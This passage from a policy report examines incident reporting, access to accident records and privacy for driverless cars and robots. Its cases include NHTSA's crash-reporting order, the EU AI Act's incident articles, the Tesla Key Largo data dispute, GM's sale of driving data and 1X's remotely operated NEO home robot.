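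NHTSA rejected a proposal to require reports of near misses because of the extra work, and reporting each one individually would be impractical. The agency estimates that each crash report takes two hours of work by engineers, managers and lawyers. At that rate, if each car in a fleet of 4,000 had one near miss a day, the reports would take 8,000 hours a day. The whole industry now spends an estimated 19,208 hours a year complying with the agency's crash-reporting order, down from 31,319 under the earlier version.

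A company could instead send a monthly count of near misses, which its software could produce automatically. The regulator would first have to define a near miss precisely, for example as braking harder than 6 metres per second squared with another road user less than two seconds away. Companies would have an incentive to tune their cars to stay just inside the limit. The count would also miss failures that don't cause hard braking, such as those involving school buses. But it would give the regulator a trend to follow in the long periods between serious crashes.

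Companies have objected to the present requirements too. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the United States, asked for a reporting deadline of five business days instead of five calendar days. It also questioned the order's definitions, and both it and the Texas transport department questioned NHTSA's estimates of the work involved. NHTSA refused a request to drop Level 2 systems from the requirements because reports on them have informed numerous investigations. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* called mandatory reporting essential.

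The complaint about workload seems weak for large companies. NHTSA's estimate averages about 175 hours a year per company, roughly a month of one person's time. Even if the true figure were three times higher, a company that runs thousands of driverless cars could easily handle the work. The complaint about the deadline is fairer, since a company that learns of a crash just before a holiday weekend may have only two working days to investigate. But the first report can be incomplete, and the company can correct it the following month.

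### Oversight through permission to expand

NHTSA has more influence over a company that needs its permission. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, builds a vehicle that has no steering wheel or pedals and cannot meet some federal standards written for cars with drivers. On 31 July 2026 NHTSA (2026) exempted the vehicle from parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, rear visibility and windscreen wipers, until 31 July 2028. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026).

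The exemption comes with what NHTSA calls an enhanced oversight condition. The agency will issue Operational Authorizations, which it may update and expand as Zoox's driving system matures. The General Order has companies report what goes wrong once their cars are operating, but with these authorizations the agency could presumably withhold an expansion until it was satisfied with Zoox's record so far. How strict the condition is will depend on what the agency asks to see and whether it ever refuses an expansion. The law firm Hunton (2026) notes that Zoox also needs permission from individual states before it can launch its service.

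Waymo's Jaguars have steering wheels and pedals, so they don't need this kind of exemption, and Waymo's robotaxi fleet, the country's largest, is not subject to the same condition. In June 2026, NHTSA withdrew its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary programme to evaluate automated vehicles and make their safety more transparent, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

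Performance standards could eventually apply to every company. NHTSA intends to define "behavioral competencies" for automated cars, with repeatable tests and with metrics that track safety after release. OMB's federal regulatory agenda lists this at the pre-rule stage, with a first request for comments scheduled for October 2026. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to finish before President Trump's term ends, according to Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*. A three-year, $5 million consortium of experts and companies will gather data for the standards.

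The United States has no national law that requires companies to share data on how automated vehicles perform. In a letter on 22 July, Sean Duffy, the transport secretary, asked Congress for mandatory safety management systems and "national data-sharing initiatives". He also asked it to lift caps on deployment and override some state laws. Congress could adopt the looser rules without the data sharing.

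### European and international rules

Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 has set the European Union's rules for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles since 2022. Manufacturers must monitor their vehicles in use, report within a month any safety-critical occurrence that needs a remedy, and report on performance every year. The events they must monitor include some that need not involve a crash, such as a vehicle driving outside its approved conditions or failing to reach a minimal risk condition when it should.

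The European annual report gives totals relative to hours of operation or distance driven, which lets regulators calculate a rate. The American order does not require this, so researchers can read about individual crashes in NHTSA's public file but cannot calculate a rate from it. The European reports go to the authorities and there is no comparable public file, so the public may never see the rates.

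The UN's broader regulation on automated driving would similarly require manufacturers to collect data from vehicles in use, compare it with the safety case they made for approval, report serious occurrences, and submit regular summaries. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the UN's vehicle forum for a vote in June. Countries then have six months to object before a new regulation takes effect, so it would not bind manufacturers before about the start of 2027. The United States does not belong to the agreement behind these regulations.

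Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 relies less on companies' own accounts. It provides for government inspectors to investigate why incidents happened and reduce the risk of more, without assigning blame or liability. Air accident investigators work similarly. People are more likely to explain a mistake to an investigator who is not trying to prosecute them. The Act also requires ministers to monitor the general performance of automated vehicles and publish a report every year.

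The Act is much harsher on concealment. A company that gives the regulator false safety information, or withholds it, may be committing a crime, and so may the senior manager responsible for that information. A more serious offence applies if the missing information concerned a danger that later led to a death or serious injury. In a case like Cruise's, an inspector could have demanded the video, and a manager could have faced prosecution for leaving out the dragging. The scheme is untested, since the government does not expect it to be fully in place until the second half of 2027.

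### Articles 72 and 73 of the AI Act

The EU AI Act also requires monitoring and incident reports for the AI systems it classes as high-risk, from the postponed dates given earlier. Article 72 requires the provider to set up a monitoring system, proportionate to the risk, that "actively and systematically" collects and analyses data on the AI's performance throughout its lifetime. A provider could not avoid this duty by installing less telemetry, as a carmaker can under the American order, because it could not then show that the system still complies with the Act.

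Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents, which include a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property or the environment, and a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report to the national authority as soon as it establishes that its AI caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and it must not change the AI in a way that could affect the investigation without first informing the authorities.

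That last rule could delay urgent updates to a fleet. If a software fault caused a security robot to injure someone, the provider would want to update the other robots immediately. It can do so once it has told the authorities, but it should keep a copy of the old version so that investigators can reproduce the fault.

The Act covers fewer physical machines than its definition of an incident suggests. As with the Act's logging duties, cars fall largely outside these articles, and a factory robot's manufacturer may be subject mainly to the Machinery Regulation. That regulation requires manufacturers to report machines that break its rules and present a risk to the authorities. An injury alone would not necessarily require a report, since a machine can comply with every rule and still hurt someone.

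### When a robot injures someone

Suppose the warehouse robot in the earlier example drops its crate and breaks a worker's foot. In the United States, an employer must notify the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) within eight hours if a worker dies, and within 24 hours if a worker is admitted to hospital, has an amputation or loses an eye. If a hospital treats the broken foot and sends the worker home, the employer usually only has to record the injury in its own log.

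Even when the employer must report to OSHA, the rule does not require it to identify the robot's software or tell the manufacturer. Ten warehouses could each report an injury caused by the same faulty weight estimate, and nothing in the reports would show that the injuries had the same cause.

The manufacturer, importer, distributor and retailer of a home robot must tell the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably suggests a dangerous defect or an unreasonable risk of serious injury. They may usually take up to ten working days to investigate first. If a robot pours boiling water on a child's hand, the manufacturer could argue that its model made a rare mistake in an unusual kitchen and that the product has no defect. That argument is weaker under the EU's product safety law, which since December 2024 has required manufacturers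 to report any accident their product caused if someone died or suffered serious harm.

Pavement delivery robots have the least consistent rules. The General Order covers vehicles made mainly for public roads, which probably excludes robots made for pavements. Any duty to report that a robot knocked someone over comes mostly from the city or state that issued its permit.

Medical devices, including surgical robots, have a much fuller reporting system. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries to which a device may have contributed. They must also report malfunctions that hurt nobody but would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. The FDA publishes the reports in a searchable database. Hospitals have to report as well, so the FDA does not depend on manufacturers alone.

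| Machine | Who reports in the US | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | Manufacturer or operator, to NHTSA | Crashes above a low threshold | 5 days, or the 15th of the next month |
| Factory robot | Employer, to OSHA | Death, hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye | 8 hours for a death, otherwise 24 hours |
| Delivery robot on pavements | Operator, to the city or state | Depends on the permit | Depends on the permit |
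| Home robot | Manufacturer and sellers, to the CPSC | A possible dangerous defect or unreasonable risk | 24 hours, after a short investigation |
| Surgical robot | Manufacturer, to the FDA; hospitals also report | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either | 30 days for most manufacturer reports, 5 working days if urgent; 10 working days for hospitals |

The medical reporting system shares some weaknesses with the one for cars. Hospitals and manufacturers fail to report many events, and the FDA warns that its reports cannot be used to calculate how often a device fails, because nobody knows how many events went unreported or how often people used the device. But a surgical robot arm that moved unexpectedly could lead to a report even if it missed the patient, whereas an employer would not have to report to OSHA that a factory robot arm had moved unexpectedly and missed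 a worker.

### Does existing policy leave gaps?

Perlo and colleagues claim in *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action* that existing policies leave gaps, and they are mostly right about incident reporting for robots. In the United States, existing laws can cover a serious injury from a factory or home robot, though none was written with AI in mind. But the information collected under these laws often leaves out what a regulator would need to recognise a software fault, such as the model version, failures that hurt nobody and similar cases at other sites.

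The argument is weaker for driverless cars, where NHTSA receives thousands of reports a year and has used its powers to obtain recalls. The remaining gaps concern mileage, near misses and verification, and the agency could largely close them by amending an existing order.

A reporting order for robots, similar to NHTSA's, could start with named manufacturers and serious injuries, and add malfunctions once regulators knew which ones tend to come before an injury. One could argue that any new system would be premature, because there are few general-purpose robots in homes and a rule written now could require data that turn out to be useless, as NHTSA found with minor collisions. But NHTSA first issued its order when robotaxis were rare, and it has since dropped the requirements that produced little of value. At NHTSA's estimate of two hours a report, reporting would take manufacturers very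 little time while there are few robots to report on.

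## Who can obtain the records after an accident

After an accident, the manufacturer usually has the best access to the records, because connected machines send it data automatically and its engineers can read the format. Everyone else depends on a legal right to the records, the manufacturer's cooperation, or both.

| Who wants the record | Usual route | Common obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The machine sends it, or a technician copies it | The machine is offline or badly damaged |
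| Owner | A tool that reads the recorder, or a request to the manufacturer | The law may cover only part of the data |
| Injured person | A lawsuit | Cost, delay and not knowing what data exist |
| Insurer | The policyholder's consent, or a lawsuit | The policyholder may have little data to share |
| Safety investigator | Legal powers to demand evidence | Too few staff to examine most accidents |
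| Police | Consent, a warrant or an offer from the company | The company may have deleted the footage |

### Benavides v. Tesla

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and went through a junction at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people, according to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

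Thadani and Siddiqui's Washington Post report, *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, used court records and testimony to reconstruct what happened to the data. Immediately after the crash, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot", which included what its cameras had detected. Tesla's system confirmed receipt, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally did.

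About two months later, David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre: the one that ran the central screen and the Autopilot control unit, which still held the snapshot. A technician copied data from the screen's computer onto a thumb drive but told Riso that the data was corrupted. The technician later attested that he had never switched on the Autopilot unit, but Tesla withdrew this testimony and acknowledged that the unit had transmitted data during the visit. An expert witness for the plaintiffs said that switching on the unit could start automatic processes, such as software updates, that put the snapshot at risk.

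The plaintiffs' lawyers tried for years to get the snapshot from Tesla, which said it did not have it. In 2024 they recovered both computers from the Highway Patrol and enlisted a hacker known as greentheonly, who had been extracting data from Autopilot computers for years. Tesla suggested switching the unit on to see what it held. The hacker objected that this could destroy the evidence, and the two sides eventually agreed on terms for him to examine the data. That October, he opened a forensic copy of the unit's contents. Within minutes he found the data marked for deletion, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

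Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. It is less clear why the company had not found them. Tesla normally indexes each snapshot by the ID of the car's Autopilot computer and by a trip ID, and can search by either, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025). An engineer and manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database. Both accounts could be true if, for example, someone removed an index entry but left the files, though that is a guess. Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" and denied any impropriety. The judge, Beth Bloom, did not find sufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered the company to pay what the plaintiffs had spent retrieving them.

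Both sides then used the snapshot at trial. A video made from it showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet (52 metres) ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet (35 metres), and planning a path through the parked truck. The plaintiffs said the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Tesla said McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road.

Both arguments have some merit. At 62 mph, a car covers 170 feet in 1.9 seconds and needs about 180 feet to stop at the hard-braking rate assumed earlier. If the car had braked as soon as it detected the vehicle, it would probably still have hit the vehicle, but at about 15 mph. An attentive driver could have started braking sooner. An ordinary event data recorder would have recorded the car's speed and braking, but not when the car detected the pedestrian.

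In August 2025 the jury held McGee 67% responsible for the crash and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla owed 33% of the compensation and all of the punitive damages, about $243 million. It had earlier refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025). A person familiar with the case told the Post that the dispute over the data had probably had a "significant impact on the verdict", but Tesla called it irrelevant in its request for a new trial.

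Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site. In November Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict, according to *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026).

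The plaintiffs needed five and a half years to obtain data that Tesla had received within moments of the crash. Greentheonly says Tesla has since tightened its controls so much that he could not extract the same data from a new crash. Tighter controls make tampering harder but also make injured people more dependent on the manufacturer for evidence.

### Owners and lawsuits in the United States

Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in a car's event data recorder belong to the car's owner, or to the lessee if it is leased. Anyone else needs that person's consent or an order from a court or another authority with jurisdiction, except for federal safety investigations, emergency medical care and traffic safety research. Manufacturers must make sure that a tool for reading the recorder is commercially available, so an insurer with the owner's consent can usually get the data without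 the manufacturer's help.

The Act covers only data the recorder retains, so it gave nobody a right to the snapshot on Tesla's servers. It also gives little help to someone injured by a robotaxi, because the company that owns the car also owns the recorder's data.

An injured person can obtain the records mainly through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant evidence from the other. Under federal rules, this evidence can include electronic data and physical objects, such as the computers in a crashed car. Each side must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and a court can penalise a party that does not.

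Discovery works badly when only one side knows what records exist. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* could not check Tesla's search of its own servers until they had found another copy of the data. If a company loses electronic data, a federal judge can tell jurors to presume that the data were unfavourable to it, but only after finding that the company meant to deprive the other side of the data. Outsiders will find that intent hard to prove when they have never used the company's database.

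A company can also hide evidence among irrelevant documents. In another lawsuit over a death, Florida judge Michael Robinson sanctioned Tesla in October 2025, according to CleanTechnica (2025). Four days before a hearing on sanctions, Tesla had produced about 123,000 pages that the judge called "virtually useless", Electrek reports. Tesla's witness said the reports the family wanted were easy to find.

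Many smaller claims cost too much to pursue. If a delivery robot breaks someone's wrist and the claim is worth $30,000, it makes no sense to spend $100,000 on lawyers and a forensic expert. The manufacturer may then never have to show anyone the robot's log.

### European rights to data

Since 12 September 2025, the EU Data Act has given users of connected products a right to the products' data. A user is someone who owns, rents or leases the product, which could be a car, a factory robot or a vacuum cleaner. The manufacturer must provide the data it can readily obtain, free of charge and at the same quality available to the manufacturer. If the user asks, it must also send the data to a third party, such as an insurer or a repairer.

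A pedestrian hit by someone else's robot is not a user and has no such right. The robot's owner could request the data and share them, but may not want to if they suggest that the owner was at fault. (Privacy law gives bystanders separate rights over recordings of themselves.)

The Data Act covers raw and lightly processed data, but not information that a company derives from them with complex proprietary software. Its preamble gives sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors, as an example of such processing. After a crash like the one in Key Largo, the owner could probably get data on the car's speed and braking, but the manufacturer might refuse to provide the list of pedestrians and vehicles the car had detected.

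The EU's new Product Liability Directive does more for injured people. It applies to products that go on sale or enter service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software as a product and sets out how a claimant can obtain evidence:

1. The claimant brings a case and presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
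2. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate.
3. The court protects trade secrets, for example by limiting who may see a document, and can require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand.
4. If the manufacturer does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective, and the manufacturer then has to prove otherwise.

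The claimant does not have to show that the manufacturer deliberately hid anything. In a European case with facts like those in *Benavides*, a manufacturer's "clumsy" search for records could therefore be enough to trigger the presumption. This gives companies a good reason to keep their records searchable.

However, the directive covers only evidence that the manufacturer has, so it does not help if the machine recorded nothing useful. Products already on the market generally stay under the 1985 directive, which has no comparable disclosure rule. A home robot bought in 2025 could remain outside the new rules for its whole working life.

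### Police requests for footage

Robotaxis and delivery robots record many events unrelated to their own driving. In Los Angeles, police obtained a Waymo car's video of a hit-and-run by a human driver and posted it online to ask for help identifying the driver, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car*. Serve Robotics, which delivers meals by robot in the same city, gave police video from a robot that two men had tried to steal.

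Voice Media Group reports that police in Chandler, Arizona, who were looking for a Jeep involved in another hit-and-run, obtained a warrant for Waymo to search its database for any of its cars that had been nearby.

Waymo says it rejects requests for footage without a warrant, court order or similar legal process, according to Gizmodo's *Waymo Says You’re Not Getting Its Footage Without a Warrant*. It can still contact the police itself, as it did in July 2026, when it alerted police in San Mateo, California, to suspected criminal activity by two teenagers in one of its cars (Michigan Public, *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*, 2026). The police then waited for Waymo's video before deciding whether to charge the teenagers, according to FindLaw.

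A warrant can come too late to obtain a vehicle's footage. After a burglar left a San Francisco yoga studio in a Waymo car, police obtained a warrant for the account details and video. By then Waymo no longer had the interior footage, and it had blurred faces in the exterior footage to protect privacy. The account details did not lead police to the burglar, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report quoted in Slashdot's *A San Francisco Burglar Escaped in a Robotaxi*. An accident victim could face the same problem, so the victim's lawyer should ask the company within days of the accident to preserve its footage.

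US law on these requests is still developing, and the most relevant recent ruling concerns phone location records. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union, police obtained a warrant for Google's records of phones within 150 metres of the building during a one-hour period. They narrowed 19 anonymous users to three named people, including Okello Chatrie. On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that obtaining this location data was a search under the Fourth Amendment, even though police received only two hours of Chatrie's movements and the data came from Google. Police therefore generally need a warrant for such records, except in emergencies. The court left a lower court to decide whether this warrant was valid.

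The ruling does not deal with video from vehicles. It relies partly on the fact that people carry phones into homes and doctors' offices, whereas a car on a public road is in plain view. Street footage probably gets weaker protection for the same reason, so Waymo's policy may be stricter than the Constitution requires. A rider's trip history seems closer to phone data, since it can reveal visits to a clinic or a friend's home. The Chandler request, which began with police asking which Waymo cars had been nearby, falls somewhere in between. If police made many such requests and obtained the footage, they could follow one person across a city.

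### Trade secrets and self-incrimination

Manufacturers have a legitimate interest in keeping some records confidential. A competitor could learn from a set of collision snapshots how far away a car detects pedestrians and where its software tends to fail. American courts can allow only the lawyers and experts in a case to see such evidence. The Data Act lets a manufacturer insist on confidentiality measures and, in exceptional cases, refuse access if it can show that serious economic damage is highly likely despite those measures.

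These measures deal with most of the concern, but they can also stop other people from learning about a fault. If the two sides settle and the evidence stays sealed, the next person injured by the same software may have to investigate the fault from the beginning.

Companies have less legal protection than individuals against having to produce records from their own machines that incriminate them. American companies have no privilege against self-incrimination, so they must hand over existing records even if these are damaging. EU competition law lets companies refuse to admit an infringement, but not refuse to produce existing documents. An individual owner facing criminal charges can refuse to testify.

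The complaint points to a practical problem, because a company that records its failures in detail gives plaintiffs more evidence than one that records little. Lawmakers could reduce this disadvantage by requiring every company to keep the same basic records. They could also protect the frank analysis that engineers write after an accident, while keeping the underlying data available to the people injured. American evidence law already has a similar rule, under which plaintiffs generally cannot use a later repair to prove that a product was defective.

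### Would aviation's approach work?

After an airliner crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) takes the flight recorders and reads them in its own laboratory. Courts cannot admit the board's conclusions about the cause in a lawsuit for damages. Federal law bars the board from releasing cockpit voice recordings, but the board publishes the relevant parts of the transcript. Victims' families get an account from a public body with no commercial stake in the aircraft, without having to know which records to request.

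The NTSB also investigates a small number of road crashes. A manufacturer that reads the crash data first can choose which facts to publish before the investigation ends. Fortune (2018) reported that in 2018 the NTSB called Tesla "extremely cooperative" in helping with vehicle data but objected when the company published details of a fatal crash during the investigation. Tesla's post said that the driver had received warnings earlier in the trip to hold the wheel.

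Fully investigating every incident would be impractical. NHTSA expects roughly 9,100 crash reports a year. If each took one investigator two weeks, the work would occupy about 365 people, nearly as many as the NTSB employs for all forms of transport. Most of these crashes are too minor to justify that effort.

A public body could instead investigate every death and serious injury, along with a random sample of lesser incidents. Companies could be required to keep the records of all other incidents for a fixed period, perhaps two years, and give anyone injured a standard file containing the machine's movements, its detections and the relevant video. This would help the person with the broken wrist, who may only need to know whether the robot detected them.

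Aviation's secrecy rules would also need to change. They exist largely because cockpit recordings contain the conversations of people at work. Conversations inside a robotaxi deserve similar protection, but that is not a reason to withhold its braking data or exterior video from a pedestrian it hit.

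## Privacy of people recorded by machines

A physical machine's cameras and microphones record whoever is nearby, including bystanders who neither own nor use the machine and have usually not agreed to be recorded. For example, video that helps an injured pedestrian prove a claim also shows other people on the street. A hosted model's logs, by contrast, mostly contain what its users chose to type or upload.

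Recordings from a home can be especially revealing. A robot vacuum cleaner may build a map to navigate, and the map may show a bed in the living room, which could mean that someone can no longer climb the stairs. The times when a robot detects nobody suggest when the home is empty. A guest who stays every Friday leaves a pattern in the log even if the robot never records the guest's name. It is also harder to keep health information from a robot than from a chatbot, because a robot has to detect a wheelchair to steer around it.

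People can avoid a chatbot whose privacy terms they dislike, but a child, cleaner or visitor has much less choice about being recorded by a robot already in the room.

### The people who label the footage

Developers train robots and cars partly on images in which people have marked the objects. In 2020, development versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 vacuum cleaner took pictures inside testers' homes. iRobot sent the pictures to Scale AI, a company that hires contractors to label data, according to PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022). Gig workers in Venezuela then shared at least 15 of them in social media groups where they talked about their work. These included pictures of a child and of a woman on the toilet.

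MIT Technology Review revealed the leak in December 2022. iRobot replied that the images came from paid testers and employees who had signed consent agreements, and that no customer data had leaked. The company also ended its contract with Scale AI. *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) reports that nearly a dozen testers then said they felt misled. Their general agreement allowed iRobot to use images for "machine learning and object detection" but never explicitly mentioned that other people would look at them. iRobot said that tests involving labelled images had additional terms.

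Clearer terms would have helped the testers but not necessarily the people they lived with. Albert Fox Cahn, who runs the privacy group Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, objected that one tester had to consent for everyone in the home. The agreement also encouraged testers to keep anything sensitive, including children, away from the robot, which is a lot to expect of a family when it moves from room to room several times a week for weeks.

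In April 2023 Reuters reported that groups of Tesla employees had shared camera footage from customers' own cars over an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. The report, carried by The National as *Tesla workers shared sensitive images and videos from customer cars* (2023), was based on interviews with nine former employees. They described footage of a naked man approaching a car and of a Tesla hitting a child on a bicycle. Tesla stated in its privacy notice that recordings "remain anonymous", but seven former employees said their software could show where a recording was made, which might reveal where the owner lived.

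Reuters contacted more than 300 former Tesla employees and got answers from just over a dozen, all anonymous. Some said they had seen footage shared only for legitimate work. The accounts of improper sharing are specific enough to be credible, but Reuters obtained none of the images and could not determine how widespread the sharing was or whether it had continued. A Tesla owner sued the company the day after the report and sought to represent other owners too (Mollman, 2023, *A Tesla owner is suing the carmaker for alleged privacy violations*). Senators Markey and Blumenthal asked Tesla whether its executives had known about the sharing.

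Tesla had a good reason to collect some of the most private footage. Cars on Autopilot had trouble backing out of garages because shadows and garden hoses confused them, so labellers marked objects in videos from inside customers' garages. The National reports that the problem was eventually solved. Labellers had to see the hoses, but they did not need the address or a way to send screenshots to colleagues. Tesla could probably have prevented much of the harm by withholding both, without giving up the safety improvement.

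### General Motors' sale of driving data

Driving data can be sensitive even without pictures. From 2016 to 2024, General Motors (GM) ran Smart Driver, a feature of its OnStar connected-car service that it promoted as a way to drive more safely. GM sold the data it collected through Smart Driver to brokers, who sold it to insurers, and some drivers paid higher premiums as a result.

Most participants joined at the dealership, through a single sign-up that also covered OnStar. Sales staff earned bonuses for enrolling customers and in many cases allegedly accepted the terms for them, according to the Oregon Attorney General's *Oregon wins $10M in driver data case* (2026). The OnStar app also showed more than 370,000 drivers as not enrolled when they were.

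GM recorded a car's position every three seconds once the driver switched it on, and a trip identifier made it possible to reconstruct the whole route, according to National Law Review's *General Motors Inks $220M Settlement Over Drivers’ Data*. An hour's drive would produce 1,200 positions, whereas the longer American crash record described earlier covers 20 seconds before an impact. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, said such data could reveal a person's hospital visits and daily routine.

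In January 2025, the FTC announced its case against GM, its first on data from connected vehicles, and it finalised its order a year later. For five years, GM may not give location or driving data to consumer reporting agencies, which compile the reports that insurers use. For 20 years, it must get drivers' express consent before it collects, uses or shares data from their cars. It must also let drivers obtain or delete their data and, where the car has the technology, switch off precise location tracking. The FTC allows some exceptions to the consent rule, such as sending a car's location to emergency services.

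In May 2026 GM agreed, subject to a court's approval, to pay California $12.75 million in penalties over its sale of driving data. The sales did not raise premiums in California because insurers there may not use driving data to set rates. But according to the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026), GM had kept data long after it needed them to run OnStar, and the settlement was the state's first to enforce data minimisation, the principle that a company should collect and keep only the data its stated purpose requires.

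On 29 October, 35 other states and the District of Columbia announced a $220 million settlement with GM over the data of nearly 10.3 million drivers. The settlement amounts to about $21 a driver and is roughly ten times what GM reportedly earned from selling the data. Hunton's *General Motors Settles Multistate Driver Privacy Claims* notes that none of the money compensates the drivers and that GM did not admit wrongdoing.

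Under the settlement, a customer who does not respond to an enrolment notice within ten days now counts as having declined OnStar, according to Sheppard's *GM’s $220 Million Multistate Privacy Settlement Follows FTC And California Actions* (2026). GM must also ask the companies that received the data to delete it. Before sharing more data with those companies, GM must get written confirmation of the deletion or a legal reason for keeping the data.

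This kind of misuse can also damage safety monitoring. GM presented Smart Driver as a safety feature. Drivers whose insurance premiums rose because of such a feature may refuse the next one, and the data would then come from a less representative group of drivers.

### 1X's NEO and its remote operators

NEO is a humanoid home robot from the American-Norwegian company 1X. Buyers could order it from late October 2025, for $20,000 or $499 a month. It works on its own by default, but can do only basic chores that way. In early 2026, BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* estimated that the robot probably couldn't handle a task lasting more than 30 seconds alone. For chores it can't do by itself, the owner can book a session in what 1X calls Expert Mode, in which a 1X employee controls the robot through a virtual reality headset.

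SMARTmania's Czech report *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes how a remote operator connects to a robot in someone's home. The owner chooses a time, then lets the operator in with a voice command or on a phone. The operator, who works in the United States, sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head, at about adult eye level. While the operator is connected, the light rings on the robot's ears are a different colour.

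1X promises to blur people in the images that operators of its NEO robot see, and it lets owners mark rooms that the robot may not enter. Blurring people does not hide letters on the table or what people say aloud. It may also make the robot less safe, because an operator who sees a vague shape beside the table may not notice that it is a toddler reaching for a cup. Closing a room protects privacy more reliably, but it also stops the robot from working there on its own, so an owner who closes the bathroom to NEO still has to clean it.

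These controls mainly protect the owner. A babysitter may not know that someone is watching or what the coloured lights mean, and someone in the next room cannot see the lights. SMARTmania reports that the owner can also control the robot from anywhere with a phone app and a headset. An owner could use this to check on a pet, but also to spy on a partner or a carer, which limits on 1X's own staff would not prevent.

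Bernt Børnich, 1X's founder, describes privacy as a sliding scale on which the robot works better the more data its owner provides, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. Each session with a remote operator also helps train the model that runs NEO. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* reports that owners can decline to share data for training, and that 1X says it does not sell the data or use them to build a profile of the user. But a remote session requires live video, so an owner who doesn't want strangers looking in can use NEO only for chores it can do alone.

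1X's promises are better than none, and Expert Mode is more open than a hidden operator would be. But GM also stated in its privacy policy that it did not sell driving data. An outside auditor could check how often operators connect, whether the owner approved each session and how well the blurring works. Børnich accepts that some risk of a security breach remains, according to The Jerusalem Post.

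There is still little public evidence of how these controls work in customers' homes. In October 2026, 1X's order page still listed American deliveries as starting that year, and Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* described this as a company plan. It is unclear whether any buyer had received a robot by then. In one early press trial, with a person controlling every movement, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher.

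### One delivery robot under the GDPR

Suppose a company sends a delivery robot with cameras through a European city. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable person, including a recognisable face on video, even if the company doesn't know the person's name. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, has published guidelines on video devices (2020) and connected vehicles (2021). The vehicle guidelines advise companies to process data inside the vehicle where possible, but they don't cover filming in public places because national laws on it differ. The video guidelines therefore fit the robot's cameras better.

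**Responsibility.** The controller is whoever decides why and how to use the data. Here that is the delivery company, though the robot's maker also becomes a controller if it uses footage to train its own models. A private individual can also be a controller. In February 2023 the Dutch regulator concluded that Tesla owners were legally responsible for what their parked cars filmed in Sentry Mode, a security feature. The National reports that the regulator did not fine Tesla, which had made changes such as pulsing the headlights to warn passers-by. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that this did not cover a home security camera that also filmed the street.

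**Legal basis.** The company cannot get consent from everyone before the robot films them, so it would probably rely on its legitimate interests. It has to identify a real interest, such as delivering goods without hitting anyone, show that the filming is necessary for that interest, and weigh the interest against those of the people filmed. The outcome depends partly on what people can reasonably expect. According to the video guidelines, a sign does not change those expectations, so a company cannot justify intrusive filming just by announcing it.

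The company has to show that each use of the footage is necessary. To avoid pedestrians, the robot has to detect people but not identify them, and it can discard most images within seconds. Keeping video of a collision is also easy to justify. Using footage for training is harder to justify, because the company might manage with fewer clips, blurred faces or paid volunteers. Face recognition would be harder still, since the GDPR generally prohibits using biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Ordinary footage of someone in a wheelchair does not automatically fall under these stricter rules, even though it may reveal something about the person's health.

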